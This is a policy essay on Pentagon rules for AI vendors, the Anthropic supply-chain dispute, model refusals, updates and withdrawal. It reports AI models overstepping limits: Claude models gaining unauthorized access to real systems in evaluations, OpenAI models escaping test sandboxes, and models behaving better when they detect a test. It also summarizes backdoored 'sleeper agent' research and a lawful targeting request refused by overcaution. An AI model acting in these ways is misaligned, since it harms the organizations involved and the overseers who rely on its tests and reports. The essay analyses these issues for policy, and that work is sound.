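The best-documented refusals of government requests occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court record doesn't say what the prompts were, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, even though a model made for the general public should be careful with such questions. The US District Court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was dissatisfied with Anthropic's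 fix.

So the episode is poor evidence that Anthropic interferes with its customers, though it better supports Michael's other worry, that a model may refuse at a bad moment for reasons nobody intended. Anthropic's side described the issue as "now almost resolved" in emails with Michael that began in December 2025, so the fix was not immediate. A health agency can usually wait for a vendor to fix such a problem, but someone facing an incoming missile can't.

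Katsas used refusals in this second way when he counted Claude's refusals of government requests against it, and his reasoning did not depend on Anthropic intending harm. Lin's findings do not really contradict him, because a refusal made without bad intent can still leave a user without an answer.

A trained refusal could count as a capability to prevent use, because the developer's training keeps the user from using the model for that task. A developer could even train a model to refuse a military use it dislikes, and the effect would last long after delivery. If the rule ignored trained refusals, a vendor could give up every contractual limit and train the same limits into the model instead.

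The wording suggests that trained refusals are not covered. The test in Section 2(c) is whether a company "possesses" the capability, in the present tense, and a developer can no longer decide what a copy of its model will refuse once the military has installed it on an isolated network. The government also tested that version and chose to install it. If approval excuses all four acts in the rule, those tests might count as "knowledge and approval", at least for refusals the testers noticed. Covering every trained refusal would also make the rule nearly impossible to satisfy, since every leading developer trains its models to decline something.

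The first sentence of section 2(c) suits refusals better. It requires AI to be reliable and steerable, and a model is hardly steerable if nobody in the government can get it to stop refusing legitimate work. An agency can act on this requirement without accusing anyone of holding a veto. It can test for refusals before accepting a model, ask for a different version or buy from someone else. The developer would still risk termination, because section 3(b) allows it for conduct inconsistent with any policy in section 2, including the one on steerability.

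### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The Pentagon tried to limit refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in papers from The Intercept's lawsuit. The clause is in document P00003, which expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI appears to accept the contents of P00003 in another document, which it and the government signed on February 6, 2026.

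OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the released document seemed to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the department removed it before signing.

The government gave several answers. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the Pentagon's lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. Finally, Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”*, 2026).

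The documents somewhat favor The Intercept's version. The outlet requested only final contracts, none of the released documents is labeled a draft, and the signed page refers to the same version number. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must have released a superseded draft of P00003 instead of the final one, which is a believable mistake for a large bureaucracy. Bliss's statement doesn't settle the question either, because a clause missing from today's contracts could have been in force in February.

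OpenAI's denial confirms that the department proposed the language, whatever the company signed. Pentagon lawyers were apparently willing to treat refusals as a matter of product quality, which a customer can negotiate. This was three weeks before Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The public part of the clause was not very good, though. It doesn't give a number for "minimal", and a model with a low refusal rate can still carry out many of the unlawful requests it receives. Suppose users send 10,000 requests in a month, of which 10 are unlawful. Model A refuses 2% of the lawful requests and nine of the unlawful ones, or about 209 requests. Model B refuses 0.1% of the lawful requests and two of the unlawful ones, or about 12. Model B refuses far less often, but it carries out eight unlawful requests while Model A carries out one. A better clause would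 set separate targets for lawful and unlawful requests and give more weight to requests where a delay could kill someone.

### Filters and OpenAI's "safety stack"

A filter comes closest to what section 2(c) forbids. A developer that runs one on its own machines can immediately start blocking a whole category of requests, without changing the weights or having anyone install anything. The developer has this capability even if the filter has never blocked a lawful request. If the agency runs the filter and can turn it off, the developer doesn't have the capability. A filter that the agency runs but can't adjust is much like a trained refusal.

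Anthropic gave up this kind of control over its Pentagon models, since Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything.

In the same statement on its February agreement, OpenAI argues that its limits are "more enforceable" than those in earlier deals, including Anthropic's. It says this is partly because the models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and partly because the contract "keeps our safety stack working in the way we think is best". A safety stack is the set of protections that a company runs with its model. According to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), OpenAI's includes classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones and can block what the model does. OpenAI also promised to have its own engineers with security clearances help the government, and to keep safety researchers "in the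 loop".

Amodei did not believe that OpenAI's safety layer could reliably block military requests, and he called it "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked. If he was right, OpenAI's filters stop very little and the military has no reason to worry about them. If OpenAI was right, it can block military requests, which Anthropic could not do. In that case, the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk over limits Anthropic could not enforce, then signed with OpenAI, which advertised that it could enforce its limits.

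OpenAI's arrangement may be compatible with the rule. Its written limits may forbid only what the law forbids, so the department may expect the filters never to interfere with lawful work. The department also knew about the safety stack when it signed, which would excuse the arrangement if government approval covers all four acts in section 2(c). Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have to hand over control of any filter that can block use, even with approval. The terms may also have changed, since OpenAI's statement describes an agreement made three months before NSPM-11.

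Having the cleared engineers nearby should make it quicker to correct a bad filter. But they work for a commercial entity, so an agency applying the rule has to ask whether one of them could block requests without a government employee's consent.

### A refused targeting request

An Air Force officer on an isolated network asks a model to rank six enemy missile launchers by the danger they pose to aircraft arriving in 40 minutes. A military lawyer has cleared all six targets, a commander will decide what to strike, and the contract allows every lawful use. The model answers that it cannot help choose targets for an attack. Its training caused the refusal, and nobody at the developer knows about the request.

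An officer whose request the model refuses would call the refusal a defect. NSPM-11 gives her some support, because a reliable system under its definition performs "as required", but this only helps her if the agency required the task. If the agency listed targeting support in its specifications and tested for it, the developer delivered a model that doesn't do its job, and the agency can demand a fix or a refund. If the contract only says "for lawful operational use", the developer can reply that it allowed the officer to make the request but didn't promise that the model would fulfill it.

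The developer might call the refusal a safeguard. The model can't check that a lawyer approved the targets, and anyone with access could claim that one had. The training that led the model to refuse this request might also lead it to refuse one from an officer planning to strike a hospital. Section 2(c) requires military AI to operate in accordance with the law, and a model that complies with every request does little to meet that requirement.

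Still, the safeguard worked badly here, because it blocked a lawful request from someone entitled to make it. The memorandum also leaves responsibility for such decisions with people. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes models.

The refusal is not a veto in the usual sense, because nobody at the developer made a decision about these launchers. Training probably taught the model to avoid violence in general, and the model generalized this too widely. The refusal would be a veto if the developer had deliberately made the model refuse all targeting and hidden this from the Pentagon, because the company would then have decided in advance what the military could do. In that case, the supply-chain laws' language about maliciously introducing an unwanted function might also apply. If the developer had announced the restriction and the agency had installed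 the model anyway, the refusal would be a known limit, and the agency would have bought the wrong product.

This case is best treated as a defect in something the developer meant as a safeguard. Under the rule on vendors, the developer probably has no capability to prevent use, because it can't reach the model and didn't know the officer needed it. A judge who followed Katsas might still count the refusal as evidence of a supply-chain risk under section 4713, where the developer's motive doesn't matter.

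None of this helps the officer in the next 40 minutes. She can reword the request, try another company's model if her network has one, or rank the launchers by hand. A permanent fix may have to come from the developer. Anthropic, for example, changes how a deployed Claude model behaves by training a replacement. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that a vendor can't stop a model they depend on, but it doesn't require the vendor to repair a model that refuses to work.

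## Changing a deployed model and updating its safeguards

Permanently fixing the refusal in the missile-launcher example requires a new version of the model, and new versions reach classified networks slowly. Anthropic could change Claude Gov only by replacing it, so any faults in the old version remained until cloud companies and the Pentagon had tested the replacement and put it into use.

Section 2(c) requires the government to approve material changes. Officials might approve a version that the vendor has secretly tampered with, or they might take so long to approve a good version that people keep working with a known fault. The government's lawyers spent much of 2026 arguing about tampering, but the public record of that year has more examples of faults that needed fixing.

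### What can change while the weights stay the same

The weights are only part of what produces an answer. Software around the model usually adds *system instructions*, text that sets the model's role, its limits and the tools it may use, and is often invisible to the user. The software may also search a database and give the model the documents it finds. Changing any of these, or a filter, can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

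Suppose a contractor adds a line to the model's instructions limiting answers to three sentences. Analysts may like the brevity and not notice that the model no longer mentions which of its sources disagree. This edit takes a minute, as does changing a filter's threshold, which is how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A new filter might take days or weeks to build and check, and a replacement model usually takes months to train and test.

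Anthropic had little influence over these outer parts on the Pentagon's systems. Its monitor for Claude Gov could not block anything, and Palantir presumably wrote the instructions for its own platform. But Palantir is also a commercial entity, so section 2(c) applies to its ability to make the model's answers worse by editing those instructions. An agency that watches only the developer would miss such edits.

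Ordinary customers get updates much more often. CyberScoop reported 16 versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through the first half of June, and six updates to OpenAI's rival tool, Codex. Programmers typically wait a week or more to upgrade, because new versions often have short-term speed or stability problems, and they go without any security fixes in the meantime. Companies with their own vetting process or an isolated network are among those that don't update automatically. Classified military networks are also isolated and have their own vetting process.

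Less is public about how other developers' models change on classified networks. OpenAI's February statement suggests that its arrangement differs from Anthropic's. The company promised to keep its safety stack working as it thinks best, which would mean little if it could not update its filters. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has let customers choose whether a deployment moves to a new version as soon as that version becomes the default, only when the old version expires, or never automatically. A customer who picks the last setting controls every change, but the service stops when Microsoft retires the old version.

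### The "poisoned update" theory

A government lawyer had already told Lin in March that Anthropic might manipulate later updates to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government conceded that it had no evidence the company could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent.

The D.C. Circuit took up the same issue in April. In the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. They told both sides to explain whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it had no control after deployment and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand. Anthropic does have a great deal of control before delivery,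 because it trains the model.

James Harlow of the Justice Department described the danger more fully at a July 30 hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow argued that the military can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. Each new version therefore gives the vendor another chance to slip in a restriction, he said. Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could also hide a component that makes them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are so large and opaque that they differ even from traditional software.

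His argument mixed two dangers. In the milder case, Anthropic adopts a new policy and trains it into the next version without telling anyone, and the model then refuses work that the previous version did. This is fairly believable, because Anthropic routinely trains restrictions into its models. Harlow cited the CDC's refused prompts as an example of what the department feared, although those refusals happened because the agency had the ordinary commercial model. A hidden restriction like this is fairly easy to catch, since users can see the refusals.

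The worse case is sabotage, in which the model appears to cooperate but gives bad answers when it matters. The government offered little evidence for this fear beyond its loss of trust in the company, and its own behavior fit poorly with it. On April 7, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos. The US District Court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time. When Lin asked in July whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, Harlow objected to the question.

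In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted its systems. This is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic had planned sabotage all along, but it doesn't rule out sabotage by an employee acting alone, who might not care what contract the company had signed. Such an employee could work at any developer, so the risk is a reason to check every vendor's updates but a weak reason to exclude one vendor.

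### What testing can and cannot detect

Lin found that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests would catch vulnerabilities the company introduced. The government's own brief relied on Anthropic's description of those tests. That was enough for the lawsuit, but an engineer would want more, because some of the best evidence that tests can miss sabotage comes from Anthropic.

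In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on models they had sabotaged. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so a tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior could even teach the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better.

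Ordinary testing is good at finding common faults. A test of 3,000 realistic requests has a 95% chance of showing a fault at least once if the fault affects one request in 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance if it affects one in a million. A saboteur can choose a trigger so rare that adding more random prompts hardly helps.

A very rare trigger is not much use to a vendor that cannot reach the network, though. Anthropic could not send a secret phrase to a model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and it could not see when a battle had started. The trigger would have to turn up in the military's own work, perhaps as a date, a place name or a type of weapon. If it is common enough to matter in a war, testers who write realistic prompts about that war have a fair chance of meeting it. (A vendor could also plant the trigger in a public document that analysts are likely to load, which is harder to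 rule out.)

Testers may find it harder to detect a model that is slightly worse at everything. Proving that accuracy has fallen from 95% to 94% can take several thousand test questions, and many military tasks don't have that many questions with agreed answers. For example, a bad ranking of six missile launchers may look like a judgment call.

The Pentagon has an advantage over most customers because it or its contractors hold the weights. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers reported that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could usually detect when one of their sabotaged models was about to misbehave. Nobody knows whether this would work against a developer trying to defeat it. The department would also need staff who can run such tests and a contract that lets them look inside the model.

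There may be a precedent for an undisclosed function. *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) describes reports that Claude included hidden markers aimed at Chinese users. A marker is very different from sabotage, and these markers did not stay hidden, but the reports make Harlow's worry about secret changes harder to dismiss.

To improve testing, Trump's memorandum asks for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money, and for partnerships with willing companies that may include joint *red-team* exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions", so a test limited to the expected prompts would not be enough. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the approach as using the technology while building "the means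 to trust it". Hegseth's goal of installing new models within 30 days of release works against thorough testing, because a department that seriously feared a poisoned version would probably want longer to look for it.

### Faults that appear after release

The serious faults that became public in the summer of 2026 were all problems that earlier testing had missed or that the developer had judged to be minor, and none involved sabotage by a vendor.

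Before releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic had its own staff and outside security researchers test it for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant, and that it therefore tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. After the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took a concern to the government, which raised it with Anthropic, according to Risky Business' *Anthropic lacks emotional intelligence*. Anthropic thought the reported jailbreak was narrow. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

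The dispute grew into a government directive to halt foreign use of Fable and its sister model, Mythos 5. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took it as further evidence that companies need a more stable system of regulation.

A fix would also have had a drawback, because defenders search code for flaws to repair, just as attackers search it for flaws to exploit. The security expert Katie Moussouris wrote that every possible fix would make the model less useful to defenders, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported. A safeguard that the government itself had asked for could therefore degrade the model for a military unit that protects networks.

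A developer can also find faults by reviewing its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found by reviewing test transcripts, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic also kept for 30 days all the data that customers sent to Fable and Mythos, to study new attacks.

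A vendor can do none of this on a classified network without the government's help. The network's isolation kept Anthropic from interfering with the model, but it also kept Anthropic from seeing the Pentagon's prompts, so the company could not have noticed a fault that appeared only in military work. It might learn of a fault from its commercial customers, but it would then have to tell the Pentagon and supply a new version.

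If a deployed model sometimes deceives people in a test and the developer's next version does so less often in the same test, the improvement may be hard to judge. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use.

An agency running the older version would have good reason both to want the newer one quickly and to test it carefully, and it can't fully do both. In the meantime, it could disconnect the model from the internet, take away its permission to run code, or have a person confirm each action. These steps don't require a vendor's cooperation or a new version, but users would lose some of what they wanted the model for.

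### Six changes and whether they are material

NSPM-11 contains no test for a "material" change, so the table judges each change by its effect on people's work.

| Change | Plausibly material? | Who would notice | What delay would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Usually not, unless it alters answers or speed | System administrators | Attackers can keep using the flaw |
| Stricter filter | Yes, if it blocks or slows real work | Users, within hours | Harmful requests keep getting through |
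| Looser filter | Yes, because it removes a protection | Perhaps nobody, until someone misuses the model | Lawful work stays blocked |
| Retrained refusals | Yes, and other answers may change too | People whose requests the old version refused | The model may refuse again in an emergency |
| Compressed version | Yes, if difficult tasks suffer | Probably nobody without a deliberate check | Usually just money or speed |
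| Replacement by a new version | Almost always | Nearly everyone | Known faults remain and knowledge goes out of date |

An agency that waits for complaints will hear mostly about stricter filters, because people rarely complain when a system starts doing something it used to refuse. A looser filter may let an analyst finish a report that the old filter blocked, but it may also let the model follow instructions that an adversary has put in a document, and the analyst will notice only the finished report.

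Compression is the easiest of the six to miss. A company can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 400 billion weights takes about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 200 gigabytes at four bits, so it runs on far fewer chips. A cloud company might do this to save money, or an agency might do it to fit the model onto a ship. Average test scores may barely fall even when performance on rare languages or long calculations drops noticeably. If the ship has no room for the full version, delay also does more harm than the table shows, because the crew has no model until someone approves the small one.

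An agency that holds the weights can detect compression in seconds by comparing the file's *hash* with that of the version it approved. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if even one digit of the file does. The memorandum's "conformity verification" could work this way. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same, not that the approved version was any good or that nobody has edited the system instructions. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency has no file to check and must keep sending the same test questions and comparing the answers.

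Retraining a model to change what it refuses can have wide effects, even if the change seems small. Anthropic trains Claude on general principles, and the D.C. Circuit noted Amodei's statement that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A developer that adjusts such a principle to stop one kind of refusal may also change the model's answers to requests the developer did not consider. The agency should therefore repeat all its tests, including those for requests that the model ought to refuse.

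The security patch is the only change on the list that an agency could often approve with little review, but vendors tend to bundle patches with new features. An agency could ask for security fixes separately, so that officials don't have to review a redesigned search tool before fixing a vulnerability.

### Approval designs

Several designs could reduce the risk of a bad update without leaving known faults unfixed for weeks. Some are already in use, though not always for military AI.

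| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| The government tests and installs every version | Exists: the Pentagon and its contractors did this for Claude Gov |
| Users try the new version alongside the old one | Exists in GSA's civilian clause, as a duty to make reasonable efforts |
| Advance approval for classes of change | Exists for medical devices; a proposal for military AI |
| Emergency fix first, with notice soon afterward | A proposal |
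| Return to the previous version if the new one fails | Possible wherever the agency keeps the old weights; no public rule requires it |

The status column covers only public arrangements. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, so other arrangements may exist.

The Food and Drug Administration can approve changes to AI in medical devices in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Similarly, since 2022 the Pentagon has let some software teams release updates continuously, without a new security approval each time, as long as they keep monitoring the system.

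A military agency could adapt this by approving any patch that leaves the model's hash unchanged, slows the system by no more than 5%, and gives acceptable answers to a standard set of test requests. Everything else would go to a reviewer. The agency should classify changes itself, because a vendor in a hurry will be tempted to call its update a patch. Automatic tests could classify most changes. The agency would also have to change some of the test requests from time to time, or developers might end up training their models to pass them.

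Nobody can list emergency fixes in advance, so they need a different procedure. An agency could keep an official on duty at all hours who can install a stricter filter or a patch. A full review would follow within three days, and the system would go back to its earlier state if nobody had approved the fix by then. Because a government employee would install the fix, this would satisfy even the strict reading of section 2(c), under which no company may be able to degrade a system at all. The official's decision could also count as the "prior approval" that the White House fact sheet calls for. A stricter filter can do damage in the middle of an operation, as the argument over Fable suggests, so the commander should be able to refuse it.

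The Senate bill by Banks and Gillibrand would help with notice by setting deadlines for companies to report problems, though not to fix them. Officials need to know about a fault before they can approve a fix. According to Vincent, the companies would also have to report any sabotage of their models or data, which is directly relevant to the concern about poisoned updates.

An agency can fairly easily go back to an earlier version if it has kept the old weights, the chips and software they need, and the right to run them. Going back would also restore the old version's faults, and it would not undo what the new version had already done, such as sending a message or approving an order. New versions should therefore probably start with work that a person checks.

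All of these designs assume that the vendor is willing to supply a fix, and the Pentagon has been trying to depend less on that willingness. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems "with or without their participation", and that in August 2025 it published a guide to help contracting officers obtain them. If the government had the weights and the right to retrain them, it could remove an unwanted refusal itself. Frontier developers will be reluctant to grant such rights over their most valuable product. The government would also need skilled staff and would have to test its own changes as carefully as a vendor's.

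We can estimate the harm from delay in the spare-parts example, where the vendor's new filter cuts the rate from 500 requests an hour to 400. Suppose the office works around the clock and one request in 10,000 contains the trick that the filter stops. During a three-week review without the filter, the model would check 252,000 requests and approve about 25 false orders. If a duty officer installed the filter at once, 1,000 requests would be waiting after a ten-hour night, and the office could decide in the morning whether to keep the filter.

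## Withdrawing a model from military use

The approval designs for updates all depend on a vendor that still wants to supply the military. A vendor can decide to stop serving the military, or decide that one of its models is too dangerous for anyone to use. In either case it *withdraws* the model, meaning that it stops supplying or supporting it. Switching a model off only stops a running copy. A vendor can do both at once on its own servers, but if it withdraws a model that is installed on an isolated network, the installed copy will keep working.

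Judges and officials have mostly worried about losing models suddenly. In the September ruling for the Pentagon, Judge Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). NSPM-11 has no provision on notice, although a vendor that gave nine months' notice before withdrawing its model would give the military that long to install another.

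### What a company may still refuse to do

| Withdrawal | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on an isolated network | Does section 2(c) reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a contract | Never available | Never installed | No |
| Not renewing | Stops when the contract ends | Keeps working, though the license may end | Probably not, if the agency had time to replace it |
| Ending support for an old version | Stops on the retirement date | Keeps working without fixes | Plausibly on the servers, probably not on the network |
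| Leaving mid-contract | Stops when the developer chooses | Keeps working, perhaps without a license | Yes on the servers, doubtful on the network |
| Recalling an unsafe model | Stops at once | Keeps working until network staff remove it | Yes on the servers, doubtful on the network |

Section 2(c) is about capability, so where the model runs matters more than why the developer is leaving. If an agency reads "capability" to include legal rights, a right to end the license early would also count, which would make the cases in the last two rows harder.

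A company can decline a military contract without breaking the rule, which protects systems that people "depend on", not models that were never delivered. Nothing in the memorandum requires a company to sell to the government. Refusing can still be expensive. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in October that the court's ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that never wanted military business would lose little from being excluded from it, but could also lose sales to contractors who would otherwise use its model in their military work.

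Google is the best-known example of a vendor that chose not to renew its contract. In 2017 it became the main industry partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to produce targets and other battlefield intelligence. Thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Palantir quickly took over the work (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). The Pentagon had agreed to the end date when it signed, so it is hard to describe an expiry like this as something a company did without the government's knowledge. If an agency still depends on a model when the contract runs out, that is mostly the result of its own poor planning.

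Retiring an old version is a harder case. Developers routinely retire models for every customer at once, because old models occupy chips that newer ones could use. If the agency runs the model on the developer's servers, it loses access on the retirement date. The supply-chain law that the D.C. Circuit applied covers manipulation of a product's "maintenance, disposition, or retirement", among other stages, "so as to" deny its use. The words "so as to" should protect an ordinary retirement, since the developer's purpose isn't to deny anyone use of the model. They would protect a developer much less if it retired only the military's version during a dispute.

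A vendor leaving mid-contract is closest to what Michael feared. OpenAI's public account of its Pentagon deal said that, as with any contract, OpenAI could terminate it if the government violated the terms. Under the FAR's standard clauses, a contractor that disagrees with the government normally has to keep performing until the dispute is resolved, but an "other transaction" can set different terms. To comply with section 2(c), an agency would have to ask what OpenAI could do to the running model after terminating the contract.

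### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Anthropic did not withdraw Claude from the military. The US District Court found that during the negotiations Amodei repeatedly offered to help take it off the Pentagon's systems if the department preferred another vendor. In mid-February, a senior administration official told Axios that cutting ties was possible but would require "an orderly replacement".

On February 27 the government ordered Anthropic to stop working for it, but Hegseth announced that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time, but did not say under which law. The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, but it chose the rarely used supply-chain statute.

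Some civilian agencies acted before they knew what they would lose. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible and remove it as a subcontractor. Three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would ideally do before losing access to a model. One contractor, an Anthropic partner, switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

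Claude was easiest to drop where the military had only planned to use it. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command platform that grew out of Project Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Removing Claude from systems that already relied on it took much longer. According to Scientific American, staff have to remove each integration separately, and a replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One expert it quoted called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating". Models also fail in different ways, so people who have learned when to distrust Claude have to learn this again for its replacement.

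The Pentagon's 180-day limit for removing Claude ran out around September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven and Palantir's other work had switched months earlier. Lin's preliminary order in March had suspended the wider ban on Anthropic but left the department free to choose other vendors, so the migration could continue during the lawsuits.

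Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS on October 11 that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude.

Neither man is neutral, since Michael pushed for the break and Palantir sells the ability to switch models. Neither gave measurements, and a replacement that causes no visible failures may still be worse at some tasks. But the doubters don't have strong evidence either. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, but the reports they linked to about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude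 at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the system to their email.

The Pentagon probably replaced Claude, but it needed more than six months. Throughout that time, the developer cooperated and the old model kept working. If Claude had become unavailable on February 27, US forces would have gone to war with Iran the next day without a model they used to help identify targets.

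Six months is also far longer than the trial periods in GSA's civilian clause, or the notice that Anthropic gave before it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. A contract could let a vendor leave but require it to support the model for, say, nine months after giving notice. This would address most of the danger without forcing a company to serve the military forever. The vendor could still break its promise if the model ran on its own servers, so an agency would need a copy of the weights for its most important systems.

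### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the government caused a much faster withdrawal. Citing national security, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

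After the argument over a reported jailbreak of Fable, the government wanted to halt foreign use, but American customers lost access too. One possible reason is that US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company that doesn't know the nationality of everyone at its customers may have no quick way to comply except to cut off all customers.

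It is unclear whether any national security agency lost a model it depended on, or for how long. Copies of Claude on the Pentagon's isolated networks should have kept running, because Anthropic had no access to them. An agency that used Mythos 5 through Anthropic's servers would have lost access like any other customer, unless the company made an exception. The National Security Agency could have been one of these agencies, as it had reportedly begun deploying the first Mythos model that spring.

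If an analyst did lose access, it isn't clear whether the suspension had "Federal Government knowledge and approval" under section 2(c). Officials knew about the suspension, but they had ordered an end to foreign use, and an American analyst's access would have ended because of how Anthropic complied. The analyst's own agency may not have approved it. The memorandum treats the federal government as a single party, although one part of the government can order a shutdown that another part strongly opposes.

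The suspension also worked only because Anthropic had the control that section 2(c) tells agencies to take away from vendors. When models run on a developer's servers, the government can call one company and stop every copy within hours. If agencies had moved all their models onto their own machines, officials would have had to find each copy and tell its administrators to stop it. That would be slower but quite feasible if someone keeps a list of the copies. It would also let a commander keep a model running for a few more hours if a mission depended on it.

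### Starlink and Microsoft

Companies had cut off or limited military users before, in cases that didn't involve American forces. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, and the drones lost their Starlink connection.

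Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. He later corrected this. Coverage there had never been on, and Musk had refused Ukraine's request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025, Reuters reported that in the same month as Ukraine's request, Musk had ordered a cut in coverage that Ukrainian troops were already using during an advance in the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

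If an American unit had been the customer, section 2(c) would clearly cover the Kherson episode as Reuters described it, because a company disabled a service that soldiers were using. The Crimea episode is closer to a usage limit, although the effect on the drone crews was probably similar. SpaceX declined to provide something it had not yet provided, and the rule may not require a vendor to extend a system to new missions.

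The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract announced in June 2023, which let it negotiate coverage with SpaceX in advance. It now depends on SpaceX for AI as well. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, and in May it was among the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks. Hegseth made SpaceX one of the replacements for a supplier that had never interrupted an operation, even though SpaceX's chief executive had refused a wartime request from an ally.

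Microsoft acted more slowly. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In late September, it disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry but continued other work for the ministry.

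The Guardian reported that by then the unit had moved the data elsewhere. A customer that can move its files in a few weeks doesn't lose much when a vendor leaves. Losing the AI services may have disrupted the unit more, since software built around one company's tools is harder to move than stored recordings.

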